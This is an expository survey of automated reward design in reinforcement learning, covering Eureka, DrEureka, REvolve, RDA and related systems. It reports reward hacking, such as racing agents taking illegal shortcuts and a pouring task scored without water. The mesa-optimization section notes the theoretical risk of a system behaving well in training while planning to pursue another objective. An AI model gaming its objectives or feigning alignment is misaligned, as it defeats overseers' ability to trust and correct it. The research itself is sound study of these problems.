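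A team score can be a misleading measure of what one agent has learned. In one navigation task, two agents succeed when both are at their goals at the same time. A short training run raised the joint return of a Disco103 agent and its learning partner by 1.066. Luo and Li then paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, and the return was 0.119 lower than before any training. Most of the team's progress had come from the partner and from habits that worked only for that pair.

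They then extended the training to about a million steps:

| Navigation after about a million steps | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Team return | 1.83 | 1.74 |
| Tasks completed with own partner | 67.7% | 94.5% |
| Tasks completed with unfamiliar partners | 46.1% | 95.0% |

The difference in return is small and was significant in only one of two statistical tests, but the difference in completed tasks is large. Luo and Li think that the Disco103 pairs settled into compromises that kept their distances to the goals short without getting both agents there. If so, this is ordinary misspecification, because the reward gave credit for being near the goals, while the people who set the task wanted both agents to reach them. A better rule for learning from the reward can't correct this, and it may find such compromises more often.

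In the cooking game Overcooked, training with either Disco103 or MAPPO made agents worse teammates for ten unfamiliar partners. An untrained agent scores about 13 with these partners, while Disco103 agents averaged 10.0 and MAPPO agents 3.0. Nearly all the points come from two scripted partners that can cook by themselves if nobody gets in the way. MAPPO agents spent 28% of their time colliding with or blocking a partner, and Disco103 agents 13%. Disco103 teams also delivered little soup, scoring 2.8 against 18.5 for MAPPO teams. Disco103's advantage with unfamiliar partners may therefore come more from having learned less than from having learned to cooperate.

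### Incentives that the outer loop adds

In these experiments, the problem came from the environment's reward. An outer loop can also cause problems that the inner learning algorithm would have avoided by itself. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, using learners that can influence the situations they later face. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by getting better at predicting what readers will click on, or by changing the readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. Designers often want only the first, and a learner that considers only immediate results has no incentive to change its readers.

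In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its current reward but lowers its next reward by more. They set the discount factor to zero, so the inner algorithm counted only the immediate reward and should always have learned to defect. They then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones.

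Suppose, for illustration, that defecting adds 1 point now and takes 3 points from the next step. Over ten steps, an agent that always defects gains 10 points and loses 27, ending at −17, while an agent that always cooperates ends at 0. The inner algorithm favours defection because it compares actions within a single step, but the outer loop compares totals, so it copies the cooperators.

In the experiment, agents learned to cooperate when populations were large and the intervals between rounds of copying were short, even though the inner algorithm still ignored the future. Cooperation here means that an agent influences its own future for gain, which the designer had tried to rule out. In a simulated recommender, the same kind of outer loop raised accuracy faster and produced larger changes in users' interests.

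To fix this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner seldom benefited from changes it had caused. This restored the short-sighted behaviour in the simple game. But somebody had to notice the problem first. The designer had expressed the rule "do not influence the users" only indirectly, by choosing a short-sighted algorithm, and the outer objective did not include it.

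All of this evidence comes from toy settings, and population-based training is simpler than learning a whole loss. Still, the effect requires only an outer loop that selects for results over a longer period than the inner loop optimizes over, and researchers often build outer loops for that purpose. Houthooft and colleagues scored the finished policy because doing so rewards exploration that pays off late. In one of their experiments, a simulated ant had to keep learning from wherever it ended up, with no reset until it reached the target. The evolved loss seemed to steer it away from positions it could not escape, while ants trained with PPO got stuck. Shaping its own future experience was useful to the ant, but the same ability may be unwelcome in an agent that can influence a reader's interests, and the return does not distinguish between the two kinds of influence.

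### Objectives that match only during training

Another difficulty is that the outer loop evaluates an inner objective only by how it performs in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general argument. Training selects a network because it scores well on an outer objective, called the base objective. The selected network may itself work by searching for actions that do well on an internal objective, called the mesa-objective. Because training does not check the mesa-objective directly, two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on every training task get the same score, even though they may lead to different behaviour on a new task. A capable system might even behave well in training because it expects to pursue a different objective later. The paper presents this as a theoretical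 risk and does not test it experimentally.

Houthooft and colleagues trained several systems to walk an ant to a target that was always on its right, so that walking to the target and simply walking right earned almost the same return. When they moved the targets to the left, the evolved loss trained new ants to reach them. RL², which learns a single network that acts and adapts at the same time, kept sending its ants to the right, though more slowly. Houthooft and colleagues describe this as overfitting, and nothing in the experiment indicates that the RL² network had an internal objective or performed any search. But the result shows how a system can satisfy the outer objective throughout training without learning the goal its designers intended.

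An evolved loss is a simpler case because the location of the inner objective is known. Houthooft and colleagues evolved one for hopping robots using training runs of 128 policy updates, then used it to train new robots for 1,536. The new robots' performance improved for about the first 128 updates, then declined and eventually collapsed. The outer loop had scored policies only at the end of the 128 updates, so it did not select for losses that kept working afterwards. Houthooft and colleagues fixed this by starting some training runs from policies that earlier runs had trained. As with the patches to fitness functions that Lehman describes, people saw the failure and changed the outer loop to fix it.

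Such failures would be easier to spot in advance if people could read the learned rule. Learned Policy Gradient, for example, has no proof that its predictions converge, so Oh and colleagues had to test this by experiment. They found that predictions with different starting values did converge. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to translate learned algorithms into short formulas, but this worked poorly for algorithms with many inputs or with a memory of earlier steps, and Learned Policy Gradient has such a memory. They also had a language model propose algorithms as code, which people can read. This took far fewer trials than evolving formulas usually does, but it worked only when the model started from a good algorithm.

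## Language models that write reward code

In 2010, Niekum's genetic programming produced rewards as small programs, but it built them by random variation, guided only by a score. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of text and code, so even its first reward program for a running robot can include a term for staying upright. It also writes ordinary source code, which people can read and edit, unlike a reward stored in the weights of a neural network.

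### From a sentence to a reward

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Ma and colleagues built in 2023 around the language model GPT-4. It works like this:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes what the robot observes, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, general advice on format, and a description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible".
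2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Eureka trains a new policy on each working reward, using PPO, and scores the policy with the fitness function F.
4. It takes the reward with the highest F and writes a text summary of that training run. The summary gives the value of F and of each part of the reward at ten points during training.
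5. GPT-4 receives the winning reward, the summary and some tips. One tip is to rescale, rewrite or drop any part whose value hardly changes. It then writes 16 new rewards, and the next round begins.

A search lasts five rounds and so covers 80 rewards. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, or 400 rewards in all.

In one search for a running humanoid, the second round's best reward was e^speed + e^height, where height is that of the robot's torso. The summary showed the speed term climbing from about 1 to about 204 during training, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that posture was having little effect and wrote a new reward, which looks like this in simplified form:

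```
fast    = exp(speed / 5)
upright = exp(torso_height / 10)
effort  = exp(size_of_action / 5)
reward  = fast + upright - effort
```

Dividing by 5 and 10 makes posture count for much more relative to speed. Suppose the robot runs at 5 metres per second with its torso 1.2 metres up. Under the old reward, running 0.1 metres per second faster added 15.6 points, while crouching by 30 centimetres subtracted 0.9. Under the new one, the same changes add 0.055 and subtract 0.033. F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. It measures only forward progress, so the terms for posture and effort are shaping terms. The search kept them because the robot trained with them ran faster.

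When Ma and colleagues removed the text summary and gave GPT-4 only the values of F, the average normalised score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks that came with the simulator, with larger drops on the more complex robots. They point out that F alone doesn't show why a reward failed, and that the reason depends partly on the learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues had found.

### Better than the experts, by the benchmark's measure

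Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Twenty of the tasks needed two robot hands, for example to throw and catch an object. The researchers who created the tasks had also written a reward for each. Eureka outperformed these expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The 83% stands for 24 of the 29 tasks, and it includes those on which Eureka only matched the experts. The 52% comes from a score that compares how much each reward improves on training with F alone:

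(Eureka − F alone) / |expert − F alone|.

A score of 1 means that Eureka did as well as the expert reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few were extreme; one reward for opening a cabinet drawer scored 11.98. The upper limit keeps such scores from dominating the average, but the lower limit hides how bad the worst results were.

The PPO settings had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. Eureka had the advantage of using F to choose among hundreds of candidates in each search, and the test counted only the best result from its five searches. Each expert reward was a single program, and its author may have cared about things that F does not measure.

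Most of Eureka's rewards had little correlation with the expert ones, and a few had a negative correlation but still did better on F. One of these, for turning an object in a robot hand, seems to contain a mistake. Its rotation term can be as high for an object half a turn away from the target as for one that matches it. The reward still scored 1.45. As with the hungry-thirsty agent, a reward doesn't have to describe the goal correctly to train a policy that does well on F.

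This is good evidence that automation saves effort. Each search took less than a day on eight graphics processors, and nobody had to choose weights or bonuses. The figures are now mainly of historical interest. *MLREF* (2026) still uses Eureka's five rounds of 16 rewards as a baseline, but with a much newer language model. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran Eureka with Qwen3-Max and then beat it on 14 tasks, partly by keeping a pool of the best rewards found so far. It still chose the winning rewards by the benchmark's own measure of success.

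### Where the measure came from

Every benchmark task in Eureka already came with a fitness function, F. Eureka used F to select the best reward function in each round, reported it in the summaries given to GPT-4, and graded the final policies with it. Ma and colleagues also trained policies on F alone as a baseline.

If F is wrong, the search and the final grade contain the same error. Beating an expert's reward on F shows that the generated reward shapes learning better, since it helps PPO get more of what F measures, but it doesn't show that F measures the right thing. For instance, an expert might have included a penalty for jerky movement, which F ignores. Dropping the penalty could then raise F and count as an improvement.

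One of the two-handed tasks shows how much F can differ from the task description. The robot must hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and pour the water into the bucket. F counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, and it doesn't check for water. In an experiment that started from the expert's reward, Eureka raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. Neither the expert's reward nor Eureka's revision has a term for water or for tilting the kettle. The 91% therefore measures how often the spout got close to the bucket, whether or not any water came out.

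A mistake in the task description matters less. The description of DoorOpenInward gives the robot's task as closing an open door, but F requires the door handles to be more than 0.5 units apart, which suggests that the doors should end up open. GPT-4 might follow the description and write some rewards for closing the doors, but these would score badly and the search would drop them. The search could not correct a mistake in F this way.

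People also supplied the variables. Under Eureka's prompt, GPT-4 may use only inputs that the simulator already provides. On several tasks, Ma and colleagues started the search with the expert's reward instead of a generated one. This produced better results than either the expert's reward or ordinary Eureka, even where the expert's reward was poor. They suggest that experts generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. If so, Eureka takes over the combining but still relies on people to identify the variables that matter.

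In Ma and colleagues' most striking demonstration, a simulated hand spins a pen. Eureka wrote the reward, but people also divided the task into stages and chose the sequence of pen positions for the second stage. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then practised the fixed sequence, which makes up a spin. A hand trained on the sequence from the start never completed a spin.

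People still supply these inputs, even with better language models. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small version of Eureka that runs on GPT-6 Astra. Before the search begins, the researchers fix the robot's observations, how its actions control the motors, when an episode resets or ends, the PPO settings and the evaluation method. The rule for ending an episode is the same kind of choice that could make the cube-lifting arm grip its cube forever. Some systems automate more of these choices. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one that searches for the observations and the reward together.

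### Corrections from people who watched

Ma and colleagues recognised that F may not fully capture what people want, and tested this on the running humanoid. They removed F from the search. In each round, GPT-4 wrote only one reward, then a person watched the robot and commented in everyday language.

The first robot moved forward in squat jumps, so the person asked for something more like running. The next one alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. After the person commented on that, the robot hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then revised the reward to discourage hopping, but removed the penalty for a low torso that it had added a round earlier, and the person had to ask for it again.

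Twenty students who had not worked on the project then compared a video of the final robot with one of the best robot from the ordinary search. The robot trained with human comments ran a bit slower and scored lower on F, but a large majority preferred it. The study was small, covering only one task and one pair of robots.

Writing four short comments took very little effort and required no knowledge of reinforcement learning. But the comments contained information that F lacked and that GPT-4 had not inferred from a request to run as fast as possible. Somebody also had to watch every version and notice when an earlier correction had disappeared.

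*TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of feedback a standard part of its method. An expert first writes a compact description of the robot and its surroundings as a set of Python classes. A user then states the goal in a sentence, and a language model writes the reward. The system runs the code and returns any error messages to the model. This step cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost none. The user then watches a video of the trained robot and says what to change, which takes the place of an automatic search guided by F.

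Before anyone gave feedback, policies trained on these rewards roughly matched or outperformed those trained on expert rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Xie and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, used training settings that suited the expert rewards. Feedback helped most on harder tasks. In some cases, fewer than three rounds raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%.

Xie and colleagues also trained simulated robots to do six things for which no expert reward existed, such as a backflip. They watched 100 attempts at each task and judged between 94% and 100% of them successful. One task, making a four-legged robot lie down, had a 98% success rate, but the instruction didn't specify which way up the robot should be. In a separate test, one of the researchers, playing the user, saw the robot lying the wrong way up and asked for its torso to be "top down, not bottom up". The next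 reward produced the right position. A longer instruction would have avoided the problem, but the ambiguity is easy to overlook before seeing what the robot does.

Ma and colleagues suggested that a model able to interpret video could watch the robot in place of a person. Later systems do this, and some also don't use F. *RDA* (2026), for example, gives the model that writes the reward an analysis of the robot's recorded movements, whereas Eureka gives it only numbers.

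### Asking for safety in the prompt

In a simulator, a robot can often raise F by straining its motors or moving in ways that would damage a real machine. As Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka*, a search that selects for F therefore tends to prefer rewards that don't penalise this. They wanted to train a four-legged robot in simulation, then run it on a real five-metre track at a target speed of 2 metres per second.

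They made two changes to Eureka. First, they added an instruction to the prompt asking for reward terms that encourage safe, stable and smooth movement. They could have added penalties to the finished reward by hand, but then someone would have had to choose the weights, and a penalty that was too large could have made the robot overcautious. Second, they had GPT-4 choose ranges for properties such as friction and motor strength, and varied these during training so that the policy would cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. Average results on the real track were as follows:

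| Design | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eureka with the safety instruction | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Safety instruction and varied physics | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Human-designed reward and varied physics | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows both come from training without varied physics, so the difference between them is mainly due to the safety instruction. The robot could not walk at all without the instruction but covered most of the track with it. Its speed varied a good deal between trials, but not enough to explain the difference. One added request in ordinary language was enough because GPT-4 could turn "safe" into suitable reward terms and weights. This is probably the best example in this line of work of a small human input producing a large improvement.

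But somebody had to know that the instruction was necessary. They could not have learned this from F in the simulator, because the rewards that failed on the real robot ranked highest there. The instruction also affects only which rewards GPT-4 proposes. DrEureka still uses F to choose among them, so it will pick a reward with a weaker safety term if that reward makes the robot run faster in simulation. A larger search could find more rewards of that kind, although Ma and colleagues did not test this.

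Ma and colleagues could not pick the best final policy in simulation either, because each of the 16 had trained under different physics, so they ran all 16 on the real robot. They also tested 16 policies from a version in which GPT-4 chose the ranges without first seeing which ones the robot could handle. Fifteen of those made the robot move jerkily and dangerously, often tripping the motors' power protection.

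### Why generated rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks at recurring faults in generated rewards. Most of its tasks take place in small grid worlds where an agent must complete several steps, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, before it receives any reward. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote one reward for each task. In a second condition, it could revise the reward up to three times after short training runs. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

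| Task | No shaping | One generated reward | After revision | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large room | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Gap in a strip of lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Generated rewards helped a great deal on the first two tasks, but on the other two the agent did better without any extra reward. Results also varied widely between generated rewards. Wang and colleagues trained agents on the large-room task with every combination of five rewards and five random seeds. They attributed about 96% of the variation in results to the reward, though with only 25 runs the true share could be as low as 66%.

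Two faults came up repeatedly. The first, called reward flooding, is a small reward on every step that adds up to more than the reward for completing the task. One reward function for the large room gave 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. People made the same mistake in Booth and colleagues' experiment. The second is that the language model writes code that doesn't match the environment, for example by using the wrong number for an action.

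The second fault largely disappeared when the prompt described the environment better. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that explained every action and variable and listed the common faults, and gave it to Haiku and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the resulting rewards they tested used a nonexistent variable or an invalid action. On the large-room task, first attempts succeeded 79% of the time for Haiku, 91% for Opus 5 and 99.5% for DeepSeek. Revision took Opus 5 from 84% to 99.9% on the corridor task, but none of the six gains and losses they measured was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Generating four rewards and keeping the best was competitive with revising one.

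Some of the benefit of revision came from the list of faults, which people had written. In the original experiment, Haiku's success rate on the corridor task was 11.5% when it revised its rewards using only training figures. The rate was 70.7% with the list added, and 86.7% with both the list and automatic warnings about the particular run, although the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

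A search can also choose the wrong reward because it applies F too early. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, copied a partly trained policy several times, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results. On the task of opening a cabinet drawer, the ranking of rewards was unreliable while the policy was weak, and the best reward changed as the policy improved. Training first on a reward for partial progress and then switching to one closer to the task raised the peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389, and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163. No single schedule worked best for every set of rewards. Scores fell sharply between peak and final, and Eureka's results would hide a similar drop because Ma and colleagues reported the best of ten checkpoints from each training run.

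The automatic warnings that Wang and colleagues used were themselves poorly specified for some tasks. One rule flagged possible reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward but seldom succeeded. This made sense in the grid worlds, but the simulated running robots had no defined point of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared every time. The language model then removed reward terms that had been working. A one-legged hopping robot trained this way reached a return of 525, compared with 882 after the same number of episodes on the simulator's default reward. Wang and colleagues found the cause and wrote a different rule for these robots, based on whether the return was rising or falling. The false warnings stopped, but the robots did not reliably improve.

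## Replacing the measure of success with a model's judgment

Eureka could search for rewards because each of its benchmark tasks came with a fitness function F, but most new tasks don't have one. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2025) see a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone who can write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward just as easily, and the search would then save no work.

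For many tasks this is too pessimistic. A fitness function only has to detect success, whereas a reward also has to guide an untrained agent towards it. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on 12 tabletop tasks using only each task's success check as the reward. The arms succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 87% when trained with rewards from Eureka, whose language model could read the same check.

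The objection is harder to answer when success is hard to write as a formula, as with driving considerately or running like a person. Researchers have tried replacing F with people who watch the trained agents, a model that watches them, or a formula that a model writes from the task description.

### People as the fitness function

In Hazra and colleagues' REvolve system, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in each of seven generations, and the system trains a policy on each one. People then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and choose the policy they prefer or call a tie. They also tick boxes for what the policy did well and what it should improve.

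An Elo rating, the system that chess players use, turns these choices into a fitness score σ. Every policy starts at 1500. When A meets B, the formula predicts a result for A of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400)),

and A's rating then changes by 32 × (actual result − E_A), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two policies have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. A policy rated 1600 that loses to one rated 1400 drops 24 points, but it would have gained only 8 by winning.

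GPT-4 makes new rewards by changing one component of a highly rated reward or combining components from two. Its prompt includes the boxes people ticked. In one case, people approved of a car's lane keeping and collision avoidance but not its steering. GPT-4 rewrote the smoothness term to use the square of the steering variation, which penalizes small corrections less and swerves more.

Hazra and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. They also ran versions of REvolve and Eureka that used a hand-written F and training statistics in place of people. A new group of people then compared the best policies, with these Elo ratings:

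| Source of the policy | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, judged by people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, hand-written F | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, judged by people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, hand-written F | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

In REvolve, the advantage of human judgment is modest. The 46-point rating gap in driving implies that people would prefer the higher-rated policy about 57% of the time, and each method had only two training runs. But human judgment did better on all three tasks, with both search methods.

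The search that people guided also scored higher on the hand-written F, which for the running humanoid is the average forward speed, or zero if the robot falls. Its best reward produced a speed of 5.67, against 4.71 for the search that maximised F directly. The ticked boxes probably account for part of this, since people used them to tell GPT-4 what to fix, while in the automatic version GPT-4 had only statistics.

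The human judges were refining a goal that people had largely written into the prompt before anyone watched a video. The driving prompt specifies smooth driving near the centre of the road, without crashes, at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second. The same speed range appears in the hand-written F and, as a line of code, in the winning reward. The judging also took substantial work, with ten people each judging 20 pairs in every generation, or 1,400 comparisons for one search.

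### One sentence for a racing driver

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Michel Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) mostly relied on a model to watch how the agents behaved. (Eureka's first author is a different Ma, Yecheng Jason Ma.) They wanted an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that could compete with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent trained with a reward that experts and game designers had refined by hand. They kept the task description deliberately vague: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

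A search has four rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. GPT-4o receives the sentence and a list of the game's variables, with their names, types and comments. It describes the parts of a reward in English, then writes them as code and gives each a weight. The system collects ten rewards.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the judge's choices in earlier rounds.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each of the five.
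4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares all ten possible pairs of agents. It sees up to three minutes of each agent's first lap in 15-second clips, along with the game's data for each frame, and describes the two agents' clips side by side. A language model reads the descriptions and picks the better agent. It can't call a tie.
5. A statistical model turns the ten choices into a ranking.
6. A person watches the top agent and writes comments. These go into the next prompt together with the winning reward and figures from its training.

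The ranking in step 5 uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength s and assumes that agent i beats agent j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). An agent with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 three times in four. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed choices most likely. Since every agent meets every other exactly once, the model ranks the agents in the same order as counting their wins.

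The filter in step 2 checks how often a new reward would have given the higher average score to the agent that the judge preferred in earlier comparisons. If the reward agrees with the judge on P out of n comparisons, its alignment score is (2P − n)/n, so agreement on 8 out of 10 gives 0.6. This takes almost no compute because it needs no training. But Ma and colleagues found that the score predicted the judge's later choices clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons, and a search collects 40 in total. They concluded that the filter had probably not helped much.

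After the last round, Ma and colleagues used the winning reward to train a new agent from scratch, for five times as long as in the search. Each agent ran four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting in last place. They ran the whole search ten times. They also ran ten searches in which a model's description replaced the human comments, and ten in which GPT-4o wrote only one reward per round, so a person commented but the judge had no rewards to choose between.

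| Result | Judge and human comments | Human comments only | Judge and model comments | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches within the sportsmanship limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Searches with a better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Best agent's average distance from first place (m) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 |

The method can produce excellent agents. A human expert with over 25 years of experience in the series was on average 549 metres behind first place. But the human comments were the main thing keeping the agents within the limits. Seven of the ten searches failed without the comments, while two failed without the judge, a number that could easily be chance. The comments still took little effort, because one of the researchers wrote them and each search used only one set per round.

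The comparison may understate how well a model can replace the person. The model was prompted to describe the agent's behaviour without saying whether it was good or bad, whereas the person was free to criticise. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also far behind current models, so the result of three out of ten doesn't establish a limit on what models can do in this role.

### How well the judge agreed with people

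Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from the searches with human comments, and at least two of them judged each pair. The model agreed with people 74.14% of the time, compared with 78.54% for agreement between people and 50% for guessing. The model therefore predicted a person's choice nearly as well as another person did.

People judged from video alone, whereas the model also had the game's data. Its agreement with them fell to 62.96% when it had only video and was 71.48% when it had only the data. The model was therefore judging mostly from numbers that programmers had chosen to record and label, and it would probably judge worse on a task without such good data.

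The test also left out the searches that went wrong. All the pairs came from searches in which a person had been correcting the agents, so it is unknown how well the judge agrees with people about uncorrected agents. A judge that only compares agents can't reject a whole round. If all five agents push other cars off the road, it still has to choose one, and the next round builds on that agent's reward.

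Two people who read the same sentence and watched the same races disagreed about one pair in five. The sentence leaves part of the goal open, so whoever judges the races decides that part.

### Rules that the sentence left out

The search did not use a fitness function, but Ma and colleagues still needed something like one to evaluate the results. They measured how long each agent spent touching other cars and driving off the legal track, and counted any agent that exceeded the limit on either measure as finishing last. They set each limit at the highest value recorded among five GT Sophy agents they had trained. The standard for fair racing therefore came from an agent whose reward people had designed by hand.

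Other researchers had used collision time to measure sportsmanship in racing. Ma and colleagues added the off-track measure because some of their agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, even though the task description required them to obey the rules. Lehman found the same kind of repair among researchers who evolve programs and robots, but Ma and colleagues made theirs in the evaluation rather than in the search.

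The phrase "standard motorsport racing rules" also doesn't specify when a car is off the track. The game's designers had decided that a car is off as soon as any of its four tyres leaves the track, and Ma and colleagues put this rule into the prompts for the reward writer, the judge and the model that wrote comments. They add in a footnote that they put effort into naming the variables properly and commenting on them before giving them to GPT-4o.

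GPT-4o supplied the terms of the reward by itself but could not reliably weight them. All 200 of the generated rewards that Ma and colleagues examined included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving. GT Sophy's reward has terms of the same kinds. Ma and colleagues could make almost any of the generated rewards correlate nearly perfectly with the best one by changing only the weights.

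They retrained agents on the adjusted rewards from two of the weaker searches. One improved, while the other gained places in the race but collided more often than the best reward's agent. So even a near-perfect correlation could hide a difference in how heavily collisions are penalized relative to lost places. The task description includes both winning and good sportsmanship as goals but doesn't specify how to weigh them, so the comments and the judge's choices had to set that balance.

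### Scoring a robot step by step

Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, uses a more detailed judgment. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, then writes four or eight rewards with a component for each subtask. After training, it looks at images from three attempts by each policy and gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reason. RDA selects the reward with the highest average score. GPT-5 may then reword one subtask before it revises the reward. The search runs for five rounds.

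In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk up to a box, put both hands on the back of it and push it to a target. Under an early policy, the robot pushed the box by leaning its upper body on it. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both palms. The revised reward multiplies the credit for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the robot receives only a tenth of the credit, so it gains little by pushing with one hand.

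Lee and colleagues evaluated the final policies with the benchmarks' own success checks and with a rating they call "alignment," for which GPT-4.1 judged how closely videos of the robot matched the instruction. To reduce bias, they chose a different model from the one used in the search.

| Benchmark | Measure | RDA | Eureka | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
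| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 |

RDA and Eureka performed similarly on the tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded somewhat less often than Eureka but followed the instructions much better, as rated by GPT-4.1. A success check can miss this difference. In the box task, both systems almost always got the box to the target, but Eureka's robot threw it. Alignment was 0.67 for RDA and 0.29 for Eureka.

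Analyzing images of the robot seems to have made the difference. Lee and colleagues added image analysis to a version of Eureka that continued training from its best earlier policy. On the box task and a charger-plugging task, average alignment rose from 0.35 to 0.82, and success from 0.55 to 0.83.

The alignment figures are only as reliable as GPT-4.1's visual judgments. In the basketball task, the robot has to catch a ball and throw it into the hoop. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's robot a perfect 1.00, but the benchmark's check recorded no successes. The check is probably right, because Lee and colleagues themselves report that the rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it into the hoop. Without this task, RDA's average alignment on the humanoid tasks is still higher than Eureka's, at 0.60 to 0.46, but the gap is smaller.

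The model's judgment also did not replace the formula entirely. GPT-5 reads each environment's code, including its hand-written success condition, and is instructed to include a large bonus in the reward when that condition is true. The humanoid benchmark had no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them. Their six-sentence description of the box task specifies both hands and a firm contact, which is how GPT-5 could tell that leaning was wrong. The judge also sees the values of the reward components alongside the images and is instructed to use both as evidence. If a component measures hand contact badly, the judge may accept that measurement as a sign that the reward is working.

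### Metrics that a model writes from the task description

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, kept the formula but had a language model write it. Their system, LEARN-Opt, is given a description of the robot and a one-sentence objective. A model infers what good performance would look like, proposes a metric, and writes code that computes it from recorded movements and ranks the policies. The system repeats this process to produce three independent analysers. In each round of the search, each analyser selects the best of eight rewards, and the system takes the majority choice.

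Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches per task with a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano. They then retrained policies on each final reward and scored the policies with metrics they had written themselves. Eureka used those metrics during its search, but LEARN-Opt used them only in the version in the last column. For the pole and the quadcopter, lower numbers are better.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | Average with hand-written metric |
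|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (error × 1,000) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter (distance from target) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Four-legged "ant" (speed) | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Opening a cabinet (share of steps open) | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The best of ten searches beat the original reward on four of the five tasks and did about as well as Eureka or better. The average search did worse than the original reward on all five, and so did Eureka's. A user should therefore expect a poor reward from a single run of LEARN-Opt, and after ten runs would still have to identify the best one. Cardenoso and Caarls did this with their hand-written metrics, but they designed the system for users who have no such metric and would need some other way to choose.

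Using the hand-written metric during the search raised the average on every task except the pole. The gain was large for the ant and the quadcopter and slight for the humanoid and the cabinet. So the model's metrics were usable but often guided the search less well than the ones people wrote.

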